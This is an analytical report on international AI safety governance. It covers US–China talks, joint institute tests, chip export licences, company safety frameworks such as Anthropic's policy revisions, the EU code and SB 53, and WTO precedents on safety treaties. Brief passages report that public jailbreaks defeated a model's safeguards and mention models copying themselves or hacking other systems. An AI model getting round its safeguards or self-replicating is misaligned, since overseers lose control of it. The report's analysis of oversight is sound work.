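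Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in overseas data centres. China threatened countermeasures the next day. Bessent said Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced that Chinese buyers could get with a licence, and that they had ordered few.

The AI talks continued despite the new restrictions, which is mildly encouraging. But both governments have let trade negotiators run them, so a collapse of the truce could interrupt the safety work too, as a trade dispute interrupted the American technology deal with Britain. China has also cut off contact over other disputes, cancelling several military talks with the United States in 2022 after the Speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

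The arrangement also has an advantage, because Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng speak regularly about trade and can raise an AI incident even if their governments never finish the formal channel.

### What safety institutes have agreed and published

The British and American governments signed a memorandum on AI safety testing on 1 April 2024. They promised to develop a common approach to evaluating models, run at least one joint test on a publicly available model, exchange staff, and share information about models' capabilities and risks. The memorandum did not give either country's AI safety institute access to unreleased models. Developers grant that access under separate voluntary agreements with each government.

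Britain made similar arrangements with Canada and Singapore that year. The later technology deal between Britain and the United States also supported cooperation between their institutes, but didn't give the institutes any new powers.

In autumn 2024, the institutes carried out the first joint test of an unreleased model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and how well its safeguards worked. The American institute found that the model solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best model in the comparison. Publicly known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) defeated its built-in safeguards in most cases.

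A month later the institutes published a similar test of OpenAI's o1, which solved 45% of the same 40 challenges. Reusing a test lets governments measure how quickly a dangerous skill is improving. But o1 did worse than the best comparison model on a set of British challenges, so even two institutes that worked closely could rank the same models differently.

Both reports came out shortly after the companies released the models. The institutes had no power to delay either release, and a bad result would not have obliged the companies to do anything. The reports are still the most concrete products of any agreement in this section, because outsiders can read what the testers did and what they found.

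Both institutes changed their names in 2025. The British one replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. The Commerce Department also told CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. If a joint test convinced British officials that they needed a stricter law, CAISI would have instructions to oppose it.

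### The network that dropped the word "safety"

Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member. The founding members wanted a common technical understanding of AI risks and how to reduce them.

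In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. The tests covered general knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model invented facts when summarising a text. The testers learned that small differences in how they set up an evaluation could noticeably change the score. Later exercises covered AI agents, including whether an agent would leak private information or help with fraud.

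In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name fits what the members had mostly been doing. It probably also made it easier for the Trump administration to stay, since countries that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to run tests.

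However, a network devoted to measurement is unlikely to produce the shared thresholds that governments promised at Seoul. Even if every institute agreed on a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and a new model scored 60%, somebody would still have to decide whether that score made the model too dangerous to release.

### A Gulf chip deal

The United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI partnership in May 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The Emirates had plenty of money and electricity for data centres but needed American permission to buy the best chips. American officials worried that Chinese users would get the chips or gain access to them through rented computing power.

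According to the White House's summary of the exchange, the United Arab Emirates would invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it builds at home, bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, and protect American technology against diversion. Both governments published summaries, but apparently not the full agreement.

The more specific obligations are in export licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and gave the Saudi company Humain a similar allowance. It made both approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements but did not publish them in detail.

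A licence works differently from a promise between governments:

1. The buyer applies for a limited number of chips and accepts the conditions.
2. The seller ships them, and the buyer reports on where they are and who uses them.
3. American officials can ask to inspect the site, although they need the host government's cooperation.
4. If the buyer breaks the conditions, the United States can penalise it and refuse the next shipment.

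The threat in the last step remains credible because the chips arrive in instalments. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the preliminary deal would allow the Emirates up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. If that figure still holds, G42's first licence covered roughly a third of its yearly allowance, so the company has a good reason to keep following the rules. This leverage would shrink if G42 had all the chips it wanted or could buy equally good ones from China.

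These conditions overlap with frontier safety only in protecting model weights from theft. OpenAI is a partner in a large data centre planned for Abu Dhabi, and a developer that runs its models abroad has to put their weights there too. Guards, access controls and staff checks would make those weights harder to steal. But the public terms don't require a test before release or a report when a model deceives its users, so a company could meet every known condition while running a dangerous model.

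The United States could add such requirements to future licences, for example by allowing only models that an AI safety institute had tested. This would be a smaller version of Trager and colleagues' plan to keep chips from countries with poor oversight. It would also give the US government control over what counts as safe in another country.

### The San Francisco Declaration

In November 2026 the United States tried to extend the security part of these deals to a larger group. It leads Pax Silica, an initiative begun in December 2025 to protect AI supply chains, and on 15 November some of its members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity.

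Early accounts differed on who had signed. NDTV's *Amid Nvidia Row, India Joins US Push To Secure AI Supply Chains*, relying on the Financial Times, listed nine governments: the United States, Japan, Australia, Israel, the United Kingdom, South Korea, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The State Department's list includes a tenth, Singapore. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would sign the following week, but they do not appear to have announced doing so.

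Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the full text. Most of that text defines two things the signatories want to protect. One is critical infrastructure, such as ports, power supplies and communications networks. The other is sensitive technology, including software and knowledge "whose unauthorized transfer or misuse could pose significant risks" to economic and national security. Model weights would easily fit that definition, and "misuse" could cover a terrorist's use of a model as well as a rival's theft of one.

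After the definitions, the signatories affirm that protecting these things is a "shared endeavor". The text doesn't list any measures they must take, set a deadline or include a procedure for dealing with a signatory that does nothing. It doesn't name China, although American officials plainly had China in mind.

Five proposed working groups would do the practical work, including one on the security and resilience of AI. The participants discussed what the groups could deliver in the next six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a report from the Emirati state news agency. It also says that an Emirati official discussed end-to-end security for models with the president of CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company. This could lead to a common standard for guarding model weights, but stricter rules on developers look less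 likely because another of the groups is supposed to develop "pro-innovation" policies.

China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed groups and divisions along ideological lines. The signatories evidently didn't see the group as closed. The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* reports that within days Australia had agreed to its own dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, and Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean supports the initiative but acknowledges complaints that it is unfocused, non-binding and oddly selective, since it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

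### Which of these deals would be hard to break?

| Deal | Content | What the public can read | Verification | Leaving or ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China understandings | Warnings, dialogue, human control | Short summit statements; some claims only in interviews | None announced | Easy: stop answering |
| Agreements between institutes | Shared methods, joint tests, staff exchanges | Memorandum and some test results | Each institute can repeat the other's tests if the developer gives it access | Easy: stop cooperating |
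| Emirati chip deal | Investment and protection of American chips | Summaries; detailed licence terms unpublished | Company reports and possible inspections | Costly for the buyer, which could lose future chips |
| San Francisco Declaration | Shared definitions and planned working groups | Full text | None | Easy: skip the working groups |

The deals with the most public terms are the easiest to abandon. Only one deal has real penalties, and its detailed conditions are private. Some of that secrecy is defensible, since a published list of a data centre's defences would help a thief. But because of it, outsiders can't tell whether the United States has enforced a condition or quietly waived it to help a chip sale.

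The penalties in the chip deal work because the Emirates want chips that only a few suppliers can provide. The same penalties would work much less well on China, whose companies have ordered few of the chips they are allowed to buy and are developing their own. The United States would need to offer China something else in return for inspections or binding rules on testing, and there was no sign at the 2026 summits that it had tried.

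## How do developers' own safety policies become international rules?

Governments have turned developers' safety policies into rules mainly by telling companies to write such a policy and follow it. All the main texts include a rule that a developer must publish the capability levels at which it will add safeguards or stop. Anthropic adopted this rule for itself in 2023, and versions of it now appear in a summit pledge, an EU code and a California law. Companies still set their own levels under all three.

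### From one company's policy to California law

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy's if-then commitments required Anthropic to have certain safeguards ready if a model reached a certain capability, and to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for instance, covers models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Its safeguards include classifiers (programs that block dangerous questions and answers) and tighter security for model weights.

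Anthropic hoped that rivals would copy its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and that laws would follow. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that these policies helped inform the EU's code and laws in California and New York. Anthropic is assessing its own influence here, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, also describes the frameworks as a foundation for those rules.

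The rule reached an international forum in May 2024, when sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. AGORA's copy of the pledges shows that the companies also had to explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable risk. The thresholds were supposed to align with relevant international agreements, but governments never agreed on shared thresholds, so the companies had little to align with.

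METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve policies that were public around the end of 2025. Ten came from the original Seoul signatories. The other six signatories, including IBM, Mistral and Zhipu, aren't on the list, and no government penalised them.

The published thresholds also differ. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes three levels in Meta's framework. Meta would release a model at the first level and withhold it at the second, where the model gives significant help with a catastrophic attack. It would stop development only at the third, where the model "uniquely" enables the attack. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, significant help could be enough to require a pause in development if the safeguards weren't ready.

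The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI followed in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission after consulting developers, academics and campaign groups. Signing is voluntary, but a signatory can use the code to show that it meets its binding duties under the AI Act. The safety chapter requires signatories to define risk tiers by measurable capabilities and say which safeguards each tier needs. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. This is the strictest version of the rule so far, because a regulator can question the company's judgement.

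Companies may now be readopting some of their own ideas through the EU code. METR (2025) offers a model framework that any developer can copy, based mainly on the code and secondarily on METR's comparison of company policies.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to have safety frameworks but lets them decide on any stopping conditions. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the framework must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models and how the framework aligns with national and international standards. If an international body adopts a standard for testing models, large developers will therefore have to address it publicly, even though California had no part in writing it.

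### The accord leaves the rule out

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 contains much less of the original rule. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. It is a domestic agreement, but these companies sell their models or chips around the world. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four "layers":

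1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the company's board

None of these requires a company to publish a capability threshold or to stop at one. A company could comply by monitoring a dangerous capability carefully as it grew.

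NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assessments and would gain from accreditation rules, but the question is fair, because an auditor that gets most of its income from one developer has a reason to be lenient.

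The companies have since accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Those standards could reintroduce thresholds.

| Version | What a developer must do | Who sets the thresholds | Who checks | What follows a breach |
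|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first policy (2023) | Add safeguards at published levels; pause if they aren't ready | Anthropic | Anthropic | Damage to its reputation |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Publish thresholds; don't develop or deploy a model if its risks can't be kept below them | Each company, with government input "as appropriate" | No assigned body | Damage to its reputation |
| EU code (2025) | Define risk tiers and safeguards; proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Each company, for risks that include four named in the code | The Commission's AI Office; outside evaluators in most cases | Possible fine under the AI Act, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
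| California's SB 53 (2025) | Publish and follow a framework with thresholds and safeguards | Each company | California's attorney general, without routine inspections | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord (2026) | Set up controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No thresholds required | An auditor; the accord doesn't say who chooses it | No penalty stated |

### What happens when a company rewrites its policy

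When a law requires a company to follow its own safety framework, the company's legal duties depend on what it writes there. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to stop training any model that can copy itself to other computers. California can then fine the developer if it continues training such a model. If the developer changes the promise to publishing a report on such models, it must publish the report but may continue training. The developer has then weakened its own legal duty without a vote by legislators.

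Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) dropped that general pledge. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

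Anthropic now promises to delay development in only two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

- It has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
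- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if one serious competitor is careless. A pause would probably hurt Anthropic most in that situation, which is perhaps also when outsiders would most want somebody to slow down. The old policy included plans to protect model weights from powerful states' hackers. That protection is now a recommendation to the whole industry.

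Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's revision of its safety policy at first but became more positive about it. They note that the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The new version keeps existing safeguards and adds regular reports on overall risk, which also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use. But Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also think a report is unlikely to signal danger as credibly as a pause would have.

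Another reason, according to Anthropic, is that testing didn't settle whether a model had crossed the threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. A regulator enforcing the same threshold by law would face the same uncertainty, with less access to the model.

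The revision dropped the pledge from a voluntary policy, so it didn't by itself change what California could enforce. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

That protects the legal duty from one kind of weakening, but a company can still weaken it by making its most ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and putting only what it is sure of meeting in the document that a court can enforce. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it mentioned capability tiers, safeguards, weight security and incident response, but no promise to pause. It also said that the law prevents companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly". About two months later, Anthropic openly gave up its best-known commitment and published an explanation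 and a list of changes, which is roughly what SB 53 would have required.

The two documents also cover different dangers. Williams and Freund found that the new policy no longer includes radiological and nuclear risks or refers to cyber operations. The compliance framework, as Anthropic described it, covers all of them. California's legislators had put these dangers into the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the definition includes expert-level help with nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic can't remove a subject from the statute as it can from its voluntary policy. Legislators could protect a stopping condition in the same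 way, by writing at least a minimum version of it into law.

Laws that fix too many details can become outdated, though. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July, its fifth version that year. Some of those revisions presumably reflected new knowledge, and a legislature could not amend a law that often.

### What the EU code fixes, and who refused it

The EU code lets companies set their own tiers but specifies more of their other duties than California does. Signatories must assess four kinds of risk, even if their own policies don't mention them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must give the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, normally before they release it in the EU. They must also use independent outside evaluators unless the model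 is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

The code also sets its own deadlines for companies to report incidents: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, and ten days for a death.

Anthropic signed the code, so its February revision didn't release it from these duties. It still has to decide whether each model's risk is acceptable and hold the model back if it isn't. It could try to loosen its definition of "acceptable", but it would have to justify the new definition to the AI Office, which can now seek fines under the AI Act. No public case has yet shown how strongly the office would object.

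The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed but warned that the EU's rules could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest, especially the copyright rules. No Chinese developer was on the list.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta must still obey the Act's duties on evaluating models, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and cybersecurity, but it has to show in some other way that it does. Companies that refuse the code may also face more questions from the Commission. Meta later signed the White House accord, which no regulator oversees.

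In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own framework. The maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the heaviest duties, which would have revenue of just over $500 million. The law also forbids such a company to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and leaves officials to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and their own suspicions.

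### What testing agreements give each side

Testing agreements with governments could supply some of that missing verification. In May 2026 CAISI, the American AI safety institute, announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. According to the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, the agreements cover technical tests, joint research and work on best practices, with attention to cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI said it had carried out about 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. OpenAI confirmed that it had given the government GPT-5.5 to test before its release.

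The government sees early what a model can do and has time to prepare, for example by fixing software that the model could attack. The developer gets testers who may know classified details about weapons, and can fix a weakness before the public or a rival hears of it. The developer can also tell customers that the government has tested its model, and still decides whether to release it.

Officials didn't say which models they had tested or what terms they had negotiated, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer may block publication of a bad result or whether any test has delayed a release. Unpublished tests also do little to enforce a company's published framework, because outsiders can't compare the results with the company's thresholds.

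Trump extended this approach in June with an executive order that set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it. In August the White House met large AI companies to discuss how the system would work. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government was not publishing the rules and that smaller developers were unhappy. Small companies will find it hard to prepare for a review when only their larger competitors have seen its terms.

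### Calls for coordination, and lobbying

Some developers say voluntary arrangements like these aren't enough. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety and whether that case is good enough. If governments do this through national laws, it wants them to harmonise those laws to avoid a race to the bottom. In June 2026 it went further and asked for governments to have the power to block dangerous deployments, including those of its own models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

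Public support for international coordination grew that year, notably in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Both men took their warnings to the UN Security Council later that month.

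The accord that Amodei signed seventeen days after the essay contains little of this. It provides for outside auditors or evaluators but doesn't place them inside the companies. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, but made no agreement about speed. The accord gives other governments no role. Amodei called it "a start", while Elon Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework", according to CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*.

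Industry groups are less welcoming to foreign regulators when they lobby on trade. In submissions to the US Trade Representative, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, has opposed foreign demands for source code and supported trade rules against them. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, has taken a similar position. Individual members don't necessarily share these views, and both groups were defending source-code clauses before frontier AI became a major concern.

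A company could consistently welcome evaluators it has chosen, under a contract that protects its secrets, and oppose an inspector sent by a foreign government. But a company that wants governments to be able to block its models should also want them to be able to check what it tells them. The associations' submissions could make that harder in the few cases where a safety check needs access to code.

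### Expertise offered, or rules captured?

One reading of this history is that developers offered expertise that governments lacked. In 2023 few officials could have said which capabilities to test for or which safeguards were practical. Anthropic had to build and improve its classifiers before anyone could know they were affordable. The frameworks also put duties on the companies that wrote them, unlike TRIPS, whose corporate backers wanted duties for other countries. Anthropic has also asked Congress not to override state laws unless it passes something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own strongest proposals, a condition that a company wanting only weak rules would have little reason to set.

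The other reading is capture, meaning companies shaped the rules to suit themselves. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. That can be evidence of expertise, because legislators chose rules that worked, but it also means the law required little that the leading companies weren't already doing.

Late changes to SB 53 fit the second reading better. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith. The analysis doesn't show who asked for each change, and the good-faith exception may have been added simply for fairness. The amendments also spared smaller developers the heaviest duties, which large companies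 would not want if they were using regulation to burden their rivals.

Money and access are further grounds for suspicion. OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for the company, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump (The Straits Times, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls*, 2026). This doesn't prove that the donation bought lenient terms, since Trump had opposed AI regulation for years and might have wanted a voluntary accord anyway. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump still opposes and Congress is deadlocked over.

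Expertise seems to better explain why so many texts use thresholds and frameworks. It doesn't explain why the American versions have such weak outside checks, since governments don't need a developer's knowledge to appoint an auditor or set a fine. Experts working for the Commission drafted the EU code, which requires outside evaluators and reports to a regulator. Nearly all the leading Western developers still signed its safety chapter, which was backed by a large market and the AI Act's binding duties. They could probably have accepted similar checks in the United States if the government had insisted on them.

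## Which forum prevails when two of them conflict?

International law has no general ranking of forums. If a government has joined two treaties that conflict, it usually remains bound by each one toward that treaty's other members, and a declaration or code of conduct can't cancel either. The main exception is an order from the UN Security Council, which takes priority over conflicting treaty obligations. In the few conflicts over AI so far, no forum has consistently prevailed. Governments have mostly kept the rules they already had, and the clearest change in developers' conduct came from a law that the EU could enforce in its own market.

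### What the law says

The basic rules are in Article 30 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a 1969 treaty about treaties. The United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it as law. For two treaties on the same subject, Article 30 works like this:

1. Obligations under the UN Charter come first. These include Security Council orders, so an order to guard model weights would override a trade agreement.
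2. If one treaty states that it is subject to another, the other prevails.
3. If every party to the earlier treaty also joined the later one, the later treaty prevails wherever the two are incompatible.
4. If only some of them joined the later treaty, it prevails among the countries that belong to both. Between a country in both and a country in only one, the treaty they share applies.

The fourth rule would probably matter most for AI. Suppose that Canada, Norway and South Korea agreed to inspect the source code of every frontier model before its release, and that the United States stayed out. The agreement would require Canada to inspect OpenAI's code, but Canada's trade agreement with the United States and Mexico would still protect that code unless an exemption applied. Article 30 doesn't release Canada from either obligation, so Canada would have to break one and answer to the country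 it had wronged. The United States could retaliate with tariffs, while Norway might only be able to protest, so Canada would probably break its agreement with Norway.

If the United States also joined the inspection treaty, the newer treaty would seem to prevail between countries that belong to both. But Article 30 covers only treaties on the same subject, and a panel might decide that trade and AI safety are different subjects. The International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), a report by the UN's panel of legal experts, finds no presumption that the later treaty prevails when the two come from different fields, and says governments should try to carry out both as far as possible.

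Lawyers also tend to give priority to the more specific rule, since it usually fits the circumstances better. In the Canadian example, each side could claim that its rule is the more specific one, because a source-code clause deals specifically with code and an inspection treaty would deal specifically with frontier models. According to the International Law Commission, whether a rule's date or its specificity matters more depends on the context, which leaves a panel a lot of discretion.

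Negotiators can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing a conflict clause. *Successive Treaties*, a textbook chapter by a former British government lawyer, explains that the rules in Article 30 apply only when a treaty doesn't say otherwise, and notes that governments often settle the matter expressly in bilateral treaties. NAFTA, the 1994 trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico, gave priority to several named environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol. A future trade agreement could do the same for a treaty on AI testing. Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, EU countries apply EU rules in their dealings with one another, if those rules are consistent with the convention's purpose.

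A badly written clause can leave it unclear which treaty prevails. The preamble to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a 2000 treaty on genetically modified organisms, states both that the protocol doesn't change existing treaty rights and that it isn't subordinate to other treaties. Exporters and importers of modified crops could therefore each cite the statement they preferred.

The outcome also depends on who hears the case. WTO panels rule on claims under WTO agreements, and regional trade panels normally rule on claims under their own agreement. No AI safety forum has a court. A conflict between a safety rule and a trade clause would therefore most likely go to trade experts, who would start from the trade clause and treat the safety rule as a possible excuse for breaching it.

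Soft law is in a weaker position because Article 30 applies only to treaties. If the G7's code of conduct recommended inspecting source code and a trade agreement forbade it, the trade agreement would still bind its parties. But soft law can affect what a treaty means. Under Article 31 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, anyone interpreting a treaty must consider later agreements between its parties about its meaning, even if those agreements aren't treaties. The United States, Mexico and Canada could publish a one-page statement that "source code" excludes model weights, and a panel would have to take it into account. A panel wouldn't have to give a G7 statement the same consideration, because Mexico isn't in the G7.

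### Genetically modified crops

Two WTO disputes tested how much a safety or health treaty can help a government defend itself under trade law. The first began in May 2003, when the United States, Canada and Argentina complained that the EU had stopped approving genetically modified crops. Several EU countries had also banned crops that the EU had approved.

The EU defended some of those national bans by citing the Cartagena Protocol, which lets countries restrict modified organisms as a precaution when the science is uncertain. In September 2006 the panel declined to apply the Protocol. *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law, explains that the panel had to consider only rules "applicable" between the parties, and none of the three complainants had joined the Protocol. The panel also declined to decide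 whether precaution was a general principle of law, which would have bound every country.

The EU lost. The panel found that the EU had unduly delayed the approval process for 24 of the 27 products in dispute, and that the national bans lacked proper risk assessments. It didn't decide whether modified crops were safe or whether the EU's approval law was legal.

The panel also suggested, though it didn't need to, that an outside treaty must bind every WTO member before a panel has to consider it. The International Law Commission openly disagreed in its study, according to a trade law blog's *ILC Report on “Fragmentation” is Out and Favors Close WTO-International Law Link* (2006). The Commission's view wouldn't have helped the EU, because the United States hadn't joined the Protocol, but the difference could decide a case about AI. If Britain and Japan both joined a treaty on testing models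 and then had a trade dispute about tests, the Commission's approach would let a panel consider the treaty, while the 2006 panel's approach would let it ignore the treaty until all of the WTO's more than 160 members had joined.

The EU had already resumed approvals in 2004, and ASIL reports that the EU therefore expected the ruling to have no practical impact. It still promised to comply, and agreed to a deadline of November 2007, later moved to January 2008. Six days after the second deadline, the United States asked for permission to retaliate. The EU objected and the matter went to arbitration, which the two sides jointly suspended in February 2008. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the American trade office's record of the case, still lists its status as "Pending".

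Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, both in return for regular talks with the EU. In 2015 the EU changed its law so that member countries could ban the growing of approved modified crops for reasons other than safety, such as farming policy. More than half soon did so in all or part of their territory. The complainants won the case but didn't get an open European market for modified crops.

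They may have gained more outside the EU. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, notes that the United States told the panel the EU's moratorium had contributed to restrictions in some developing countries. A public defeat for the EU could discourage other governments from copying its moratorium, even if the EU changed little.

### Plain cigarette packs

In 2011 Australia became the first country to require plain packaging for tobacco. Companies could print a brand name in a standard typeface but had to drop logos, colours and other promotional design. Australia said the law implemented its obligations under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. The treaty's members had adopted guidelines that recommended plain packs, according to *The Australia* (2021), a summary of the disputes by the McCabe Centre, an Australian legal centre that works on cancer prevention.

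Tobacco companies and tobacco-exporting countries attacked the law in three forums. The companies lost in Australia's highest court in 2012. Philip Morris then lost a case under an investment treaty between Australia and Hong Kong, because the tribunal found that it had no jurisdiction. Cuba, Honduras, Indonesia and the Dominican Republic took the dispute to the WTO, arguing that the law restricted trade more than necessary and interfered unjustifiably with trademarks. (Ukraine also complained but dropped out.)

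The investment case is a warning for AI regulators because many investment treaties let a company sue a foreign government directly. In a trade dispute, a developer needs a government to bring the case for it.

Australia won on every claim before the WTO panel in 2018, and the WTO's appeal court, the Appellate Body, upheld the result in June 2020. Australia had hoped that the treaty guidelines would count as an international standard, which would have created a presumption in its favour. The panel decided they did not, partly because they left countries free to standardise their packs in different ways. The result therefore depended on the evidence, though the complainants still had to prove their case. The panel found that plain packs made tobacco less appealing and had contributed to a fall in smoking, and that the complainants' alternatives would restrict trade just as much. The WTO's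 own summary, *Australia*, records that the Appellate Body found some errors in the panel's reasoning but none that changed the outcome.

The health texts still helped Australia defend its rules on cigarettes. The panel used the guidelines as further factual support for its conclusion that Australia had good reasons to restrict trademarks. Tobacco Control Laws' *Australia* (2020), an entry in a database of court cases, records that the Appellate Body accepted this use and noted that Australia intended to carry out its treaty obligations. The panel also relied on the Doha Declaration, the 2001 statement on medicines that developing countries had won in an argument about HIV drugs, to interpret TRIPS in the light of its public health aims.

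Of the four complainants, only Honduras had joined the tobacco treaty, so the complainants' treaty membership doesn't explain why the two disputes came out differently. The more important difference was how each defending government used the relevant treaty. The EU wanted the Cartagena Protocol to change how the panel read trade law, whereas Australia could use the guidelines as evidence alongside studies of smokers.

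A government defending an AI testing law should probably follow Australia's example. It could cite the G7's code and the Seoul statement as evidence that many governments consider a risk serious, then present its own test results. It would have less data than Australia, which could compare smoking before and after its law, because nobody can yet measure how many catastrophes model testing has prevented.

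Australia kept its law in force throughout the litigation. New Zealand said in 2013 that it would wait for the challenges to Australia's law to be resolved, and it didn't require plain tobacco packaging until 2018. The complainants lost, but their challenges may have delayed New Zealand's rule by several years.

### Rulings without an appeal court

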